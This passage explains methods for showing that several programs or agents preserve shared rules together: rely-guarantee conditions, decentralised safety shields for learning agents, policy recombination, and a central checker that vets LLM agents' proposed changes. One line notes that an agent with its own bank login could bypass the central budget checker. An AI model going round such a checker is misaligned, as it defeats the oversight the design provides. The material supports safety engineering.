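Suppose Alice's program reads the rota in one step and takes her off call in the next. Its proof relies on the assertion "Bob is on call" being true between the two steps. A step in Bob's program makes this false, so the pair fails the test, although each program's own proof is correct. If each program reads and changes the rota in one indivisible step, no other step can come between the reading and the change, and the pair passes.

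The method doesn't let anyone approve a program alone, because the test requires every other program's steps. Ten programs with 20 steps and 20 assertions each need 36,000 comparisons, and an eleventh of the same size adds 8,000 more. In a note on *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport writes that for about ten years hardly anyone understood what the method was. He sees it as one way to organise the proof of a single invariant for the whole system.

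In the early 1980s, Cliff Jones developed the *rely-guarantee* method, which replaces most of these comparisons with written conditions. Each program *i* has a *rely* condition *R*ᵢ, the set of changes that it can tolerate from others, and a *guarantee* condition *G*ᵢ, the set of changes that it may make itself. An approver first checks each program against its own two conditions. The programs then work together if

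*G*ⱼ ⊆ *R*ᵢ for every two different programs *i* and *j*.

Each program can tolerate every change that the others may make. Checking this for ten programs still takes 90 comparisons, but each one compares short conditions instead of code.

This would have helped with the price service. The agent that added the cache relied on every price change going through the existing update function. If the project had recorded that as a condition, a reviewer of the bulk update would have seen that it broke the condition by writing prices straight to the database, and would have rejected it without seeing the cache.

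The promise has to cover what an agent does when other agents are present. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* constructs pairs of agents in which one never makes requests and the other always stops when it is alone. Each agent is safe alone, but the pair may not be, because the second agent may behave differently when it receives a message.

#### Circular promises

Suppose Alice promises to stay on call as long as Bob does, and Bob promises to stay as long as Alice does. If both leave at the same moment, nobody is on call, yet neither has broken a promise, because each promised to stay only while the other did.

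One remedy is to put the promises in order, so that Bob promises to stay on call whatever happens and Alice relies on that when she leaves. Another is to make each promise depend only on the past. If both doctors start on call, and each promises to stay for the next minute if the other has been on call up to now, neither can be the first to leave without breaking a promise whose condition has been met.

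### Shields for learning agents

Researchers have used these ideas to control agents that learn by trial and error. A *shield* is software that blocks an agent's unsafe actions during and after training. With several agents, a central shield can check their actions together, but the agents must communicate with it before every move. Separate shields avoid this if each can work without information about what the other agents are about to do.

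Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give a small example of the difficulty. Two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the only unsafe result is that both choose 1. A central shield can allow the other three combinations. Separate shields can't, because they would have to let each agent choose 1, and then both could do so at once. If each shield has to be safe whatever the other agent does, both agents are limited to 0. This rules out the best result when the team's reward is highest with the first agent choosing 1 and the second choosing 0.

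*Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) presents an algorithm that divides a central shield among the agents. For each situation, the algorithm picks one safe combination of actions. It then tries to add actions for one agent at a time, and keeps an addition only if every combination it makes possible is safe. Each agent must also be able to tell which state its shield should enter next. When two agents compete for the same space, one gets right of way. In several test tasks, the agents never acted unsafely and performed about as well as agents with a central shield.

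Some rules can hardly be divided. If two agents must either both press a button or both leave it alone, separate shields can enforce the rule only by setting the choice in advance.

#### A line of cars

In *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024), the agents drive cars in a line behind a car they don't control. Each car has to stay more than 0 and less than 200 metres behind the car ahead. At first, no separate shield could guarantee this for a car with another agent behind it, because the car behind might hit it and bring it to a standstill. It could then no longer control its distance from the car ahead.

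The researchers solved this by letting each driver assume, much as human drivers do, that the car behind won't hit them. The shield of the car behind guarantees this. These guarantees start with the last car and run forward, so they are never circular.

Dividing the rule also made the shields much faster to compute. For two agents and a reduced maximum distance of 50, a central shield took 78 minutes and separate shields took 3 seconds. With the full distance of 200, the researchers stopped the central computation after 12 hours, with less than 3% complete. Computing a shield for one car took 6.5 seconds, and they reused it for all nine agents in a line of ten cars. They observed no safety violations in tests of the trained drivers.

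The method requires someone to choose the promises, a task Brorholt and colleagues call "an art". It also requires an order in which the agents can rely on each other.

#### Certifying all the promises together

Adalat and colleagues check a whole set of promises at once, so the promises don't need an order. Their software begins with every state in which no agent has broken a promise. It removes any state where it can't allow each agent at least one action such that every combination of allowed actions leads to a remaining state, and it repeats this until there is nothing more to remove. The method certifies the set of promises if the starting state remains and the promises together imply the overall rule. The two doctors' circular promises would fail because they allow a state with nobody on call.

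In one of six test environments, two agents hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third runs through. The runner must always have a way back. A shield that allows for anything the door holders might do has to keep the runner away from the doors. If the holders promise not to leave their plates before the runner reaches the goal, the runner can cross. In three of the six environments, the rule the researchers chose couldn't be divided into ordinary separate shields. In the other three, adding promises increased the team's reward, bringing it close to that of a centrally controlled team.

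The software found the promises by searching through short logical formulas, so people didn't have to invent each one. It still needed the overall rule and an accurate model of the environment with a limited number of states. Such a model is feasible to write for a grid of doors but much harder to write for a company's cloud systems.

### Recombining policies that worked before

A team cannot always avoid this work by using only behaviour that it has already tested. A *policy* is an agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation. When a single agent receives a new goal, a standard method can recombine a library of its policies into one that is at least as good as any of them. Zhao and Li (2026), in *Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?*, prove that this guarantee can fail when each member of a team recombines policies independently. For any team of two or more agents, they can construct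 a task in which the result is worse than every policy in the library, even if each agent's reward depends only on its own actions.

Suppose two robots share a narrow corridor. In one tested plan, the first robot crosses while the second waits, and in another they swap roles. If each robot picks the plan that suits it best, both enter the corridor and collide. Each robot has an accurate estimate of how well its plan works, but that estimate holds only if the other robot follows the same plan, and here the other robot has picked a different one.

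"Safe" has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere, because the theorem concerns how well the team performs, not whether it breaks an invariant. But the lesson for approval is similar. Testing a team's plan provides evidence about the plan as a whole, and an approver can't assume that this evidence covers each agent's part in a new combination.

Zhao and Li tested two agents that collected rewards on a five-by-five grid. When the agents wanted the same area but couldn't collide, they earned 38.8 points by choosing independently and 31.5 by switching plans together. When they collided every time they tried to enter the same square, they earned only 7.1 points by choosing independently, but still earned 31.2 by switching together. Switching the whole team at once never does worse than the best plan in the library, but it can't give different agents different goals. In a version where the agents'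 best areas were far apart, they earned about 23 points by switching together and about 38 by choosing independently.

### One checker for every rule

Instead of dividing a rule, an organisation can send every change through one checker that has access to the whole state. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* describes such a design. Each agent has access only to the part of the state it needs and can't change anything directly. It sends proposals to a central program, which tests them against every declared invariant before committing them. The program records each decision in a log that nobody can alter.

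In the paper's example, two agents ask to spend $45,000 and $60,000 from a budget of $100,000. The central program approves whichever request comes first and refuses the other. The proof that the program preserves its invariants makes no assumptions about the agents, so it still holds if an agent makes a mistake or follows an attacker's instructions. A merge queue gives a similar guarantee for code, but it relies on tests, whereas this program evaluates the rules themselves.

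Unlike escrow, the central program refuses a request only when the current state requires it. It also handles rules that involve several kinds of data, which would be hard to divide into portions. However, every change has to pass through it, so an agent with its own bank login could bypass the budget. Checking is quick because the agents do their slow reasoning before they submit a proposal, but the distance between servers can still limit the rate of changes. Bailis and colleagues estimate that servers in Virginia and Oregon that have to agree on each change to the same data can make only about 12 changes a second.

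An organisation can combine methods. It could apply the confluence test to each combination of rule and change, approve the confluent ones locally, divide budgets by escrow and send only the rest to a central checker. The design for the wholesale benchmark similarly coordinated only the order numbers, separately for each district.

### Who writes the rules

These methods protect only the rules that somebody has written down. If an invariant is missing or wrong, changes can pass the confluence test and still break what the organisation wanted. Bailis and colleagues therefore recommend serializable transactions to anyone who can't be sure that their list of invariants is complete. Serializability also protects unwritten rules, as long as each transaction preserves them by itself, so it may be worth the extra waiting when a team doesn't fully understand its system.

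In the central-checker design, a human expert writes an *ontology*, a structured description of the things, processes and roles in a field such as medical billing. A language model then turns the ontology's policy rules and process preconditions into invariants. A rule can go missing at either stage, and the proof would still be valid because it covers only the declared invariants. The paper explicitly excludes badly specified invariants from its guarantee, and the design lets a person with authority commit a change that breaks an invariant.

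A missing fact can be as harmful as a missing rule. If the purchasing and travel agents may each spend 50, but somebody gives a third agent a company card, every check on those two limits will pass even when the team overspends.

Bailis and colleagues leave open how a system should handle invariants that change. Under escrow, for example, a manager might lower the budget from 100 to 80 after each of two agents has received 50. The new limit isn't safe until the agents have given back 20 between them. If they have already spent 90, returning the remaining 10 would still leave the total over the limit.
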